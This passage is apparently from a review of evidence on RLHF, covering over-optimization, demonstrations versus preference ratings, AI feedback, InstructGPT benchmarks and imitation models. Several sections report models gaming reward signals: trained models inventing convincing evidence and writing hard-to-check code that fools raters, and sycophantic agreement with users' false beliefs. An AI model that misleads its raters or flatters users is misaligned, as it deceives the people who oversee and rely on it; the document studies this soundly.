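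The researchers trained models with different values of β against an earlier version of the reward model, then asked raters to compare the results with the Reddit users' summaries. With light optimization, raters liked the summaries more. With stronger optimization, the reward model predicted further improvement, but raters liked the summaries less, and eventually they preferred summaries with lower scores. The penalty is meant to prevent this problem, called over-optimization.

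The rise and fall in win rates shows that raters' judgements were a separate check on the reward model, since raters disagreed with its scores when those scores went wrong. Without this check, a win might seem circular, because the reward model is trained on ratings and guides the training, so raters could simply be confirming its scores. The early rise also suggests that the reward signal caused the improvement, although some of it may have come from longer summaries.

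Ouyang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they varied β, the strength of the penalty, for InstructGPT. Human quality scores were best when β was around 0.01 to 0.02. They were poor at 0, which removed the penalty, and at 2, which kept the model very close to its starting point. A published win rate therefore comes from a model whose amount of training was carefully chosen, and more training of the same kind could have lowered it.

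Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, also found over-optimisation when people supplied the ratings, and suspected that inconsistent ratings were partly responsible. Over-optimisation appeared when they simulated a varied group of raters and reversed a quarter of the judgements at random, but not when GPT-4 gave consistent ratings from a single prompt.

Stiennon and colleagues ran another test that required no further training of the language model. They had a demonstration-trained model write many summaries of each post, then picked the one with the highest score. As the number of summaries grew, quality peaked earlier and at a much lower level when the scores came from ROUGE, a measure of word overlap, than when they came from a reward model. The summaries were generated the same way in both cases, so the difference came from the scores used to choose between them. The reward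 model had gained information about quality from the human ratings that ROUGE lacked.

### More demonstrations or more ratings

AlpacaFarm comes closer to the missing comparison because Dubois and colleagues started every method from the same small model, Meta's LLaMA 7B. They trained it on 10,000 demonstrations, then collected human choices between pairs of its answers to 10,000 other instructions. They also tested a version trained on all 52,000 demonstrations. Crowdworkers compared each model with Davinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, on 805 instructions.

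| Training of LLaMA 7B | Win rate against Davinci003 |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| 10,000 demonstrations | 44.3% |
| 52,000 demonstrations | 40.7% |
| 10,000 demonstrations, then imitation of the answers people preferred | 37.9% |
| 10,000 demonstrations, with a reward model choosing the best of 1,024 answers | 50.7% |
| 10,000 demonstrations, then reinforcement learning from human ratings | 55.1% |

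Most of the improvement came from the first 10,000 demonstrations, which raised the model by about 420 Elo points. Reinforcement learning from human ratings added about 75. That smaller gain is still unlikely to be due to chance, since the standard error of each win rate is about 1.7 percentage points.

More training can't explain the whole gain from ratings, because choosing the best of 1,024 answers raised the win rate by 6.4 points without changing the language model. This did use much more computing power for each answer. The gain also depended on a method that could learn from the difference between good and bad answers. When the researchers trained the model to imitate the answers people had preferred, its win rate fell.

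Training on 10,000 human choices helped, but training on an extra 42,000 demonstrations didn't. This favors ratings only over demonstrations from Alpaca, a dataset produced by a language model. Those demonstrations may have been too poor to show what careful human writing could achieve.

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) show how much the quality of demonstrations can matter. They trained one copy of LLaMA 65B on 1,000 carefully chosen examples and another on the 52,000 Alpaca examples. People tended to prefer the model trained on 1,000. In a separate test, they trained a smaller LLaMA model on 2,000 answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, with or without filters for quality and style. The filters raised the average helpfulness score, as judged by ChatGPT, by half a point on a scale of 1 to 6.

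LIMA's comparison with Davinci003 attracted more attention. In 65% of cases, people either preferred LIMA's answer or thought neither was significantly better. Zhou and colleagues took this as evidence that a model learns almost all its knowledge before this later training, which mainly teaches it a suitable style. On this view, a small set of good examples may be enough.

The 65% counts ties in LIMA's favor, so it isn't a win rate in the usual sense. The two models also started from different base models, and Zhou and colleagues chose which version of LIMA to test by reading its answers to 50 prompts. They or their colleagues wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts, and they acknowledge that the groups writing the training and test prompts had been in contact. Most importantly, they never trained LIMA on preference ratings, so we can't tell whether doing so would have improved it. The experiment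 shows that good demonstrations can produce a model that competes with an older feedback-trained one.

LIMA's training also used people's preferences indirectly. Of the 1,000 examples, 400 came from Stack Exchange, and the researchers took the top answer to each question only if readers' votes had given it a score of at least 10. Those votes are a form of human feedback, even though the model was trained only on the selected answers.

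### Replacing the human raters

Even if preference training causes a gain, the preferences may not have to come from people. Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google tested this in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023). They trained one set of reward models on human choices and another on choices by the company's language model PaLM 2. They used the same preference datasets for both and trained the same small version of PaLM 2 with each reward model. This isolates the source of the ratings better than comparing products from different companies does.

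People then compared models trained on human or AI feedback with a baseline trained on demonstrations. For summaries, they preferred the human-feedback model to the baseline 73% of the time and the AI-feedback model 71% of the time. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 64% and 63%. When people compared the two feedback-trained models directly, they had no significant preference on either task. Combining human and AI ratings did not improve on human ratings alone.

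On prompts that tested harmlessness, people judged 88% of answers from the model trained on AI feedback to be harmless, compared with 76% for the model trained on human feedback and 64% for the baseline.

The AI rater didn't have to be larger than the model it rated. In one test, a small PaLM 2 model scored its own answers during training. People preferred the trained model's dialogue to the original's 66% of the time. No one had supplied new ratings, so the model must have been better at recognizing good answers than at producing them on the first attempt.

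These results show that a gain after preference training isn't proof that the model learned something only people could have taught it. They don't show that human feedback had no effect, because human and AI ratings can each cause the same gain.

People also helped define a good answer even when an AI supplied every rating used in training. PaLM 2 had already learned to follow instructions, although not through reinforcement learning. For each task, Lee and colleagues used the prompt whose ratings best matched human choices, and some prompts contained detailed instructions like those for human raters. On summaries, the AI's choices matched people's 78% of the time.

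In AlpacaFarm, the model trained on human ratings won 55% of its comparisons with Davinci003, while the one trained on GPT-4's ratings won 50%. That gap is small enough that chance could explain much of it. The crowdworkers who supplied the human ratings also seem to have come from the same group as those who judged the final answers, which may have favored the model trained on their choices.

Not every set of ratings produces a gain. Lee and colleagues also tried the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, and after they corrected for length, neither human nor AI feedback gave a meaningful improvement over the baseline.

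### Dividing a fixed budget

Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, tested how to divide effort between demonstrations and ratings. They gave each model between 100 and 20,000 training examples and varied the share that were demonstrations from all to none. The rest were pairs of answers with one marked as preferred, which they used for direct preference optimisation. They completed over 1,000 training runs on models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, covering summaries, helpfulness, following instructions and school mathematics.

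With fewer than 1,000 examples, demonstrations alone worked best. With more examples, models usually did better when a larger share were preferences. On three of the tasks, 5,000 examples with 25% demonstrations gave about the same result as 20,000 examples with 75% demonstrations. The preferences for summaries came from the data that Stiennon and colleagues had collected, so these results partly answer the original question by showing that, in a larger set of examples, ratings can help more than additional demonstrations of the kind available on Reddit.

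Training on preferences alone worked poorly, especially in mathematics. Base models often gave short answers without reasoning, and this training didn't reliably teach them to solve problems step by step. Spending less than 10% of the budget on demonstrations largely solved this problem and improved results on mathematics tests by 15 to 20%. Even the best mix of the two did only modestly better in mathematics than demonstrations alone. How much preference ratings help therefore depends on the task and on what the model can already do.

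The study has important limits as a test of human feedback. GPT-4o, not people, judged the summaries and the helpfulness of answers. For mathematics, GPT-4o also produced the training data. For their main results, Raghavendra and colleagues assumed that a demonstration and a preference cost the same, but they also tried other prices and found that preferences remained worthwhile unless demonstrations were much cheaper. The demonstrations for the summarizing task were still Reddit users' own summaries, so equalizing the number of examples did not equalize the care people had put into them.

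The Tülu 3 project published a separate version of its model after each stage of training: demonstrations, preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Anyone can compare consecutive versions, which avoids the mismatched starting points in the InstructGPT comparison. But each later version has had more data and more training, so even if it wins, the same effort spent on better demonstrations might have achieved as much.

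There is good evidence that preference training can make raters like a model's answers more, and that extra training alone doesn't explain the effect. It is much less clear whether the ratings must come from people, or whether they help more than equally careful demonstrations. None of these studies had the same people spend equal time on ratings and demonstrations for the same model and then had new raters compare the results.

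Cost may no longer be the main obstacle. Raghavendra and colleagues cite prices of about $0.67 for a human preference and $0.50 to $1 for a human demonstration. At those prices, the nearly 65,000 comparisons in the Reddit experiment would cost about $43,000, enough to buy 43,000 to 87,000 demonstrations. Demonstrations of the quality Stiennon and colleagues had in mind would probably cost more, since their raters needed thousands of hours just to compare summaries.

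## Whether approval follows correctness

Even if training on preference ratings causes a gain, raters can reward an answer only for what they notice. When a question has a right answer and raters can't easily identify it, they may reward the answer with the better argument. Their approval can then rise because the model is right more often, or because they accept more of its mistakes.

### Two ways to raise approval

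A model's approval is the share of its answers that raters accept as correct. It depends on the model's accuracy, on the share of correct answers that raters accept (the true positive rate), and on the share of wrong answers that they accept (the false positive rate):

approval = accuracy × true positive rate + (1 − accuracy) × false positive rate

Suppose a model is right half the time, and raters accept 80% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Its approval is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 60%. After further training, it is still right half the time and raters still accept 80% of its correct answers, but they now accept 65% of its wrong ones. Its approval rises to 72.5%, although its accuracy has not changed.

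If the raters had stayed equally hard to fool, the model's accuracy would have had to rise from 50% to about 81% to reach the same approval. Researchers can't tell from the two approval figures alone whether accuracy rose or the raters became easier to fool. To find out, they need tasks where they know the right answer without asking the raters.

### An experiment with known answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used two tasks in which correctness could be checked. The first used questions from QuALITY about passages of around 5,000 tokens. The model had to pick one of two answers and argue for it. Several people with no time limit had already determined the right answer. The second used programming problems from APPS. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests for its problem, 34 on average.

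The researchers trained models with about 7 billion parameters on demonstrations, then applied reinforcement learning. For QuALITY, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of answers and arguments for this task and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena.

The researchers had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model for APPS, so they studied how their raters checked code. Raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest APPS tests. This reward correlated with raters' verdicts at 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 between raters. True correctness correlated with the verdicts at only 0.49.

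In the evaluation, 35 freelancers judged the QuALITY answers and 10 students with Python experience judged the programs. They didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after reinforcement learning. The freelancers could read the passage and had three minutes to decide. The students had ten minutes and could run the programs on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

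Accuracy barely improved in any of the experiments, but approval rose in all of them.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | False positive rate | Raters' error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, verdicts on this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| QuALITY, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| APPS, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

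The error rate counts both the wrong answers that raters accepted and the correct ones that they didn't. A coin toss would be wrong half the time, so the raters in the first experiment ended up doing worse than chance, even with the passage in front of them. The false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after reinforcement learning, so their rise can't come from the trained model making its mistakes on harder questions.

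Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the experiment, made more mistakes on the trained model's output, so a few gullible raters don't explain the result. The evidence is weakest for programming, where there were only ten raters and the p-value was 0.049. The raters didn't put less effort into the trained model's output either. They used the full three minutes on QuALITY answers from both models, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540).

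Both QuALITY models invented evidence, but the trained model's was more convincing. Its argument for a wrong answer about the funding of open-access journals included precise economic figures, and a rater accepted the answer because of them. The trained model also argued consistently for one answer, while the original model sometimes switched to the other answer partway through an argument.

The trained model's wrong programs often passed every test a rater wrote. They also had fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, so raters had trouble finding mistakes by reading the code. In one example, the trained model's program passed 27% of the official tests and the original model's passed 58%. The mistake in the original model's program was easy to see, but the trained model's program passed every test the raters tried.

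The researchers also trained models with correctness as the reward. Accuracy rose, but approval rose only slightly or fell, and false positives increased much less. The QuALITY model had learned to pick the right answer without learning to argue for it, so raters often said they were unsure. Someone who looked only at approval would have concluded that this training had achieved little.

### Errors in the experiment

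Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll wanted to build on this study but found serious problems in its code. Their ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026) describes these problems.

During training, the code cut each QuALITY passage to fewer than 500 tokens. Chandna and his co-authors asked GPT-4o whether the remaining text was enough to determine the right answer, and for about 86 to 88% of questions its answer was no. The reward models received only the question, the two answers and the model's argument, without the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it.

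The model therefore had little chance of becoming more accurate, and could earn a higher reward mainly by sounding convincing. When Chandna and his co-authors ran the original code, the trained model gave the same letter, always A or always B, about 98% of the time.

They then corrected the one experiment of the three that used Chatbot Arena votes. They gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from access to the text.

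The ICLR Blogposts article also reports that the code cut off roughly a third of the programming problems and limited programs to 384 tokens. This limit may have encouraged the dense programs that raters found hard to read. The article does not include a rerun of the programming experiment or the QuALITY experiment with the other reward model, or human judgments of its corrected model's output.

The original researchers replied that they had withheld the passage from the reward model because people with little time can't check a long text either. They also said that popular training software often cuts off long inputs. The first argument has some force, since nobody can read 5,000 tokens carefully in three minutes. But a rater can at least search the passage for a quotation, which a reward model without the passage can't do. The paper mentioned neither restriction and presented its training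 as standard practice.

The raters' verdicts on the original models still stand. They show that reinforcement learning can make wrong answers more convincing to people when the reward can't distinguish them from correct ones. They are much weaker evidence that ordinary training on preference ratings has this effect. The corrections mostly did not test the programming result, but the reward in that experiment came from a pair of software tests, not a model of anyone's preferences.

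Chandna, Fluri and Carroll agree that, in theory, optimizing for human feedback clearly creates an incentive to mislead people, and they say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback. But they doubt that this experiment shows how strong the incentive is when the feedback comes from paid annotators.

We also don't know how convincing the corrected model's remaining mistakes are. Suppose the false positive rate rose from 46.7% to 70.2%, as in the original experiment, while accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. Wrong answers that people accepted would fall from about 24% to 20% of all answers, even though people would be worse at spotting wrong answers.

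### Common misconceptions

Ouyang and colleagues' results for InstructGPT on TruthfulQA are more encouraging. The test has 817 short questions, many of which invite a popular misconception. One asks whether coughing can stop a heart attack. A model can avoid false statements by replying "I have no comment", so the test also measures how many answers are both true and informative. The scores below come from models trained to mark the answers.

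| | True, 1.3 billion parameters | True and informative, 1.3 billion | True, 175 billion | True and informative, 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 31.2% | 19.3% | 28.4% | 25.1% |
| Demonstration-trained model | 32.4% | 26.7% | 51.5% | 27.1% |
| InstructGPT | 29.7% | 28.5% | 71.2% | 68.9% |

The largest demonstration-trained model made far fewer false statements than GPT-3, but nearly half of its true answers were uninformative. Adding preference training raised the share of answers that were both true and informative from 27% to 69%. Human evaluators also found what the researchers call a small but significant improvement over GPT-3. Some questions were chosen for the test because GPT-3 had answered them wrongly, which puts that model at a disadvantage. On the other questions, InstructGPT's advantage was only a couple of percentage points smaller.

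The smallest InstructGPT was an exception. It gave slightly fewer true answers than GPT-3 of the same size, but more answers that were both true and informative. About 12% of the small GPT-3's answers were true but uninformative, compared with about 1% of the small InstructGPT's, which explains GPT-3's lead in true answers.

The text mixed into InstructGPT's training may also have lowered its score. A version of the same size trained without this text gave true answers 54.6% of the time. Leaving out the text made much less difference for the largest model (75.5% against 71.2%).

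On closed-domain tasks, InstructGPT made things up more than twice as often as the demonstration-trained model. But its TruthfulQA score was twice as high, at 41.3% compared with 20.6%, in the figures OpenAI published with its announcement. Preference training seems to have made the model better at avoiding popular myths and worse at keeping to a source, so neither result measures truthfulness in general.

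A later study, *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024), found that the usual combination of demonstrations and reinforcement learning failed to improve factual accuracy and often led models to state more falsehoods. One cause was training a model on facts unfamiliar to it, which can make it more likely to make things up. This can begin with the demonstrations, before anyone has rated an answer.

### When the user is wrong

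TruthfulQA does not test what happens when the user has stated a mistaken belief. InstructGPT sometimes answered as if such a belief were true. When it was asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, its answer gave several theories, including one from "some experts" that eating a sock helps the brain leave its altered state. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the training data contained too few questions with false premises.

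Raters may also prefer answers that agree with the user. A model trained on their choices could then become sycophantic, telling users what they want to hear instead of giving accurate answers or good advice.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues looked for this preference in 15,000 pairs of answers that Anthropic had collected to train helpful models. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and agreement with the user's views. They then fitted a formula to predict people's choices from these features.

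The formula predicted 71.3% of choices in new pairs, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Agreement with the user was consistently one of the best predictors, although no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Truthful answers were also more likely to be chosen, all else being equal.

In a separate test, a user stated one of 266 misconceptions, and the researchers compared two replies, one agreeing with the user and one correcting them. The reward model for Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the agreeing reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the agreeing reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the agreeing reply higher 45% of the time. The 95% figure therefore seems due in large part to the bare correction being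 unhelpful.

People usually preferred the explained correction too, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The test was difficult because the researchers had told a model to agree with the user, used a reward model to pick the best of 4,096 attempts, and stopped raters from looking anything up. The raters had not stated the misconceptions themselves, so they weren't defending their own words, though some may have shared the misconceptions. Well-written mistakes were hard to notice, as in Hosking and colleagues' study of assertive answers.

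### How training can amplify agreement

A slight preference for agreement could have a large effect once training optimizes for it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how this could happen:

1. Raters see pairs in which one answer agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it. On average they lean towards the one that agrees.
2. The reward model learns to give agreeing answers higher scores. If raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula makes its score higher by the logarithm of the odds, log(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41.
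3. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely, so the model agrees with false beliefs more often.

For the last step, the reward formula from the Reddit experiment has an exact solution. In the same notation, where β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal trained model satisfies

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) × e^(r(x, y) / β)

Training multiplies each answer's starting probability π₀ by a factor that grows with the answer's score, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

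Suppose a model agrees with a false belief in 30% of its answers, and every agreeing answer scores 0.41 higher than every correction. The ideal trained model then agrees 39% of the time with β at 1, 49% with β at 0.5, and 76% with β at 0.2. Raters prefer agreement 60% to 40% in all three cases, and only the strength of the training differs. If the model had agreed in just 0.1% of its answers before training, the trained model would still agree in under 1% with β at 0.2, because there would be little agreement to amplify.

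Whether the reward model favors agreement depends on the average log-odds of raters choosing the agreeing answer, so a few strong preferences can outweigh many weak ones. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs and 1% of the time in a tenth. The nine pairs contribute about 3.6 in total and the tenth contributes −4.6, so the average favors correction even though raters prefer agreement in most pairs.

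Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models give higher scores to answers that agree with a user's mistake. They took factual questions and added either a user's wrong suggestion or a challenge to a correct answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, while the correcting answers scored higher on most prompts.

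The direction of this difference predicted whether optimization would increase or decrease sycophancy. A demonstration-trained model wrote several answers to each prompt, and a reward model picked the best. As the number of answers per prompt grew, the chosen answers became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward model scored agreement higher, and less sycophantic on the rest. A version of the model trained with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic overall than the demonstration-trained one.

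The theory assumes unlimited preference data and perfect optimization. Real training has neither, so the 76% in the example is not a forecast. The experiment started from existing reward models and did not examine the ratings used to train them, so it supports the last step of the mechanism better than the first.

### How strongly raters favor agreement

Users are often right, so agreeing with them isn't always a fault. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore separated valid claims from invalid ones in three sets of human preferences. A language model judged how far each answer agreed with the user, and in a check it matched the majority view of three of the researchers on 92% of examples.

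The table shows how much more often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

| Source of preferences | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid claims about morals or relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's paid raters | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena voters | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment, with raters in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

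In Anthropic's data, the preference for agreement was much stronger when the user was right about a fact than when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. This makes it less worrying that Sharma and colleagues found a link between agreement and preference in data from the same collection. A reward model could still generalize from the cases where the user is right and favor agreement where it isn't warranted.

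Chatbot Arena voters, by contrast, favored agreement most on the invalid claims. Shapira and colleagues suggested, but did not test, that the bias would be strongest when people rate answers to their own prompts. Arena voters rate answers to prompts they wrote, and some presumably voted for answers that took their side. But the datasets also differ in their topics, instructions and models, so we can't tell from these figures whether this explains the difference.

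If sycophancy came mainly from raters' taste for agreement, it should increase sharply when preference training begins. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, using three families of open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers had released a version after each stage of training. The table gives the average percentage of sycophantic answers across the three families.

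| Test | Base model | After demonstrations | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer when challenged | 67.8% | 54.9% | 52.3% |
| Sides with the user's stated opinion | 71.7% | 85.4% | 88.5% |
| Validates users or avoids challenging them when they seek advice | 47.2% | 78.3% | 78.6% |

Most of the increase in sycophancy on the last two tests came before preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 points, and lowered it or left it unchanged in the other five. On the first test, the only one whose questions had right answers, preference training lowered sycophancy in two of the three model families.

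This fits what Sharma and colleagues saw while Anthropic was training Claude 2. The model was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, and during that stage it became more likely to praise work because the user liked it and to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But when the researchers used the same reward model to choose the best of up to 32 answers from another model, some kinds of sycophancy decreased.

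Yang and colleagues studied models with only 3 to 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently. Many of the demonstrations also came from more advanced language models that had already been trained on preferences, so some of the sycophancy that the smaller models learned from the demonstrations may have started with human raters.

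## Whether the gain reaches other tasks

A win rate is an average over a particular set of prompts. A high win rate shows that raters generally prefer the model's answers for a similar mix of requests. To conclude that the model is better in general, we have to assume that the gain would also hold for a different mix and for tasks that nobody rated.

### How the mix of prompts decides the winner

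Ouyang and colleagues used customer requests that were mostly for writing and brainstorming, with far fewer for classification and question answering. A law firm that wants answers about its contracts would send a very different mix.

A model's overall win rate is its win rate on each type of request, weighted by how common that type is:

overall win rate = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Each w is one type's share of the prompts, and each p is the win rate on that type. In this example, only the shares for OpenAI's customers are real.

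| Type of request | Model's win rate | Share among OpenAI's customers | Share at a law firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and brainstorming | 80% | 57% | 10% |
| Classification and question answering | 35% | 18% | 65% |
| Everything else | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| **Overall win rate** | | **64%** | **43%** |

The model wins clearly on one mix and loses on the other, although its win rate on each type of request is the same in both. If "everything else" stays at 25%, the winner changes once writing and brainstorming fall below a quarter of all prompts. Zheng, Dou and colleagues found that real win rates also differ between harmlessness and helpfulness prompts.

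Ouyang and colleagues generally told raters to skip comparisons they lacked the expertise to judge. The average win rate leaves out those requests, so it is weak evidence about specialist work.

### What InstructGPT lost

Ouyang and colleagues also tested their models on public datasets with known answers. InstructGPT's training had lowered its scores on several of them, including these three:

- **SQuAD 2.0** asks questions about a paragraph, and the model should say so when the paragraph doesn't contain the answer.
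- **DROP** asks questions that take some reasoning about a passage, such as working out from a list of percentages which age group is the second largest.
- **WMT 2015** includes French sentences to translate into English.

The table gives scores out of 100 for models with 175 billion parameters. The third column of scores is for a version of InstructGPT trained on preference ratings in the ordinary way. For the final InstructGPT, the researchers mixed some of GPT-3's original training text into this training.

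| Test | GPT-3 | Demonstration-trained model | Feedback-trained, no added text | Final InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, no examples in the prompt | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuAD, with examples | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, no examples | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP, with examples | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English, no examples | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
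| French to English, with examples | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

Without the added text, the feedback-trained model scored about 21 points below GPT-3 on SQuAD and 15 points below it on translation. Raters still liked this version about as much as the final one, and much more than GPT-3. Researchers call such a drop in scores an "alignment tax". Ouyang and colleagues wanted to avoid it because it gives people a reason to choose a more capable model that is less inclined to do what users want.

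Training on preference ratings didn't cause all of the loss. On DROP with no examples in the prompt, most of the decline had already appeared in the model trained only on demonstrations. Some scores rose. On a test of whether one statement follows from another, the final InstructGPT got 66.8% right without examples, compared with 56.3% for GPT-3.

The scoring method may exaggerate the losses. SQuAD and DROP scores depend on how closely the words of an answer match the expected ones. If the expected answer is "25 to 44" and a model replies "It was ages 25 to 44", only half of its words match, and a simple version of the formula gives it 0.67 instead of 1. A model that has learned to answer in sentences could lose points even if it understands the passage just as well. Including examples in the prompt, which show the model what form of answer to give, reduced the final InstructGPT's deficit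 on DROP from about 12 points to 2. But even with examples, the version without the added text was still 18 points behind GPT-3 on SQuAD, so the form of the answers probably isn't the whole explanation.

### Mixing in the original training text

To reduce the losses, Ouyang and colleagues added a term to what the model was trained to maximize:

objective = average reward + γ × average log π(text)

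The reward already includes the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The new term is the log of the probability that the model assigns to passages from GPT-3's original training data, and γ sets its weight. The researchers used a γ of 27.8 and eight times as many passages as practice answers, which doubled the training time.

Mixing pretraining data into the feedback training was more effective than strengthening the penalty for drifting from the starting model. In tests on the smallest model, the penalty was raised to 100 times its usual strength. The reward fell sharply, and the scores on SQuAD and DROP never fully recovered. This is probably because the penalty applies only to the model's answers to customers' prompts, so the way it handles other text can still change a great deal.

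With the added text, the final InstructGPT matched GPT-3 on SQuAD when given examples in the prompt, and overtook it on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. It remained behind on translation, with or without examples, and well behind on DROP without them. When the researchers trained the smallest model for twice as long, its scores on DROP and SQuAD fell from above GPT-3's to slightly below.

The loss on other tasks looks smaller when the final InstructGPT is compared with the demonstration-trained model. Without examples in the prompt, InstructGPT did slightly better than that model on SQuAD, about the same on DROP and slightly worse on translation. Raters preferred InstructGPT in 73% of comparisons between the two, although its overall performance on these three tests was almost the same.

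### Model size and unfamiliar tasks

Bai and colleagues found that the effect of preference training depended on model size. They ran seven tests of knowledge, common sense and language before and after RLHF. Small models did worse afterward. Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better without examples in the prompt and about the same with them. However, these larger models did not improve on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge.

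Size can't fully explain the results, because InstructGPT shows the opposite pattern. Without the added text, preference training left the smallest version about 7 points below GPT-3 on SQuAD and the largest about 21 points below. The two projects used different training methods and mostly different tests. Bai and colleagues point out that their raters had talked to models with 52 billion parameters, so the feedback may have suited large models best. They also listed the possible answers in the prompt for multiple-choice questions, which tends to help large models and hurt small ones.

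The researchers also tested programming, which hardly appeared in the conversations used for preference training. They gave this training to models already trained on Python code. The larger models got better at writing short programs, and the smaller ones got worse. This is good evidence that a gain can reach tasks that raters rarely saw. But the improvement was modest, and the original code model did slightly better than the preference-trained models when its prompt included a couple of examples. Preference training may therefore have made an existing skill easier to use instead of adding a new one.

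InstructGPT's behavior in other languages also suggests that the gain reaches other tasks. Over 96% of its training data was in English, but it could often follow instructions in other languages. When asked in Swedish for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 responded with more writing prompts. InstructGPT wrote the story, but mostly in English, and it kept using the Swedish word for frog, calling the character "the groda". The researchers picked this prompt to illustrate the point, so the example doesn't show how often InstructGPT succeeded.

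### Exam scores before and after RLHF

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared GPT-4 before and after RLHF on multiple-choice questions from a range of exams. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that the model's exam ability came mainly from learning to predict text, and that RLHF did not significantly affect it. Gains on some exams and losses on others could cancel out in these averages, which also don't cover written answers.

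The same publication reports that raters preferred GPT-4's answers to GPT-3.5's on 70.2% of 5,214 user prompts. On a simulated bar exam, GPT-3.5 scored 213 out of 400, in about the bottom tenth of test takers, while GPT-4 scored 298, in about the top tenth. InstructGPT had a similar win rate over prompted GPT-3, at 71%, but when the benchmark prompts included examples, the two models tied on SQuAD and InstructGPT scored slightly lower on DROP. The two win rates aren't strictly comparable because the prompts and raters were different. Still, a win rate of about 70% can accompany either a large increase in ability or no detectable increase on these tests.

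### Models that imitate ChatGPT

If raters respond mainly to the manner of an answer, a model should be able to win their approval by copying the manner alone. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) came close to testing this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They trained GPT-2 and LLaMA models with up to 13 billion parameters to imitate ChatGPT's answers, taken mostly from conversations that users had posted online. The imitators learned how a feedback-trained model writes but had no preference training of their own, so the study does not compare models with and without such training.

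About 70 crowdworkers compared the models' answers to 255 prompts without knowing which model had produced each one. They rated about 70% of the best imitator's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's, which was more than the researchers had expected.

They then tested the models on factual knowledge, coding and a broad set of exam-style questions. General imitation did not improve on the base models' scores in any of these tests, and some scores fell. The table shows results on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions where an answer counts as correct only if it exactly matches the expected one.

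| Training | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| ChatGPT's answers to all kinds of prompts | 10 | 15 |
| ChatGPT's answers to similar factual questions | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. Training on a narrow set of similar questions closed much of the gap, but training on a broad set widened it. Exact matching penalizes a model that has learned to chat, so part of the fall may again be due to the form of the answers. The broad training also failed to improve any of the other scores, which the form of the answers doesn't explain.

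The imitators did pick up ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model also used one 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained imitator did so 81% of the time. A second answer from ChatGPT itself used a list 83% of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, an imitator explained the difference between two machine-learning methods with an opening overview, a list and a closing summary, just as ChatGPT had, but its explanation was completely wrong.

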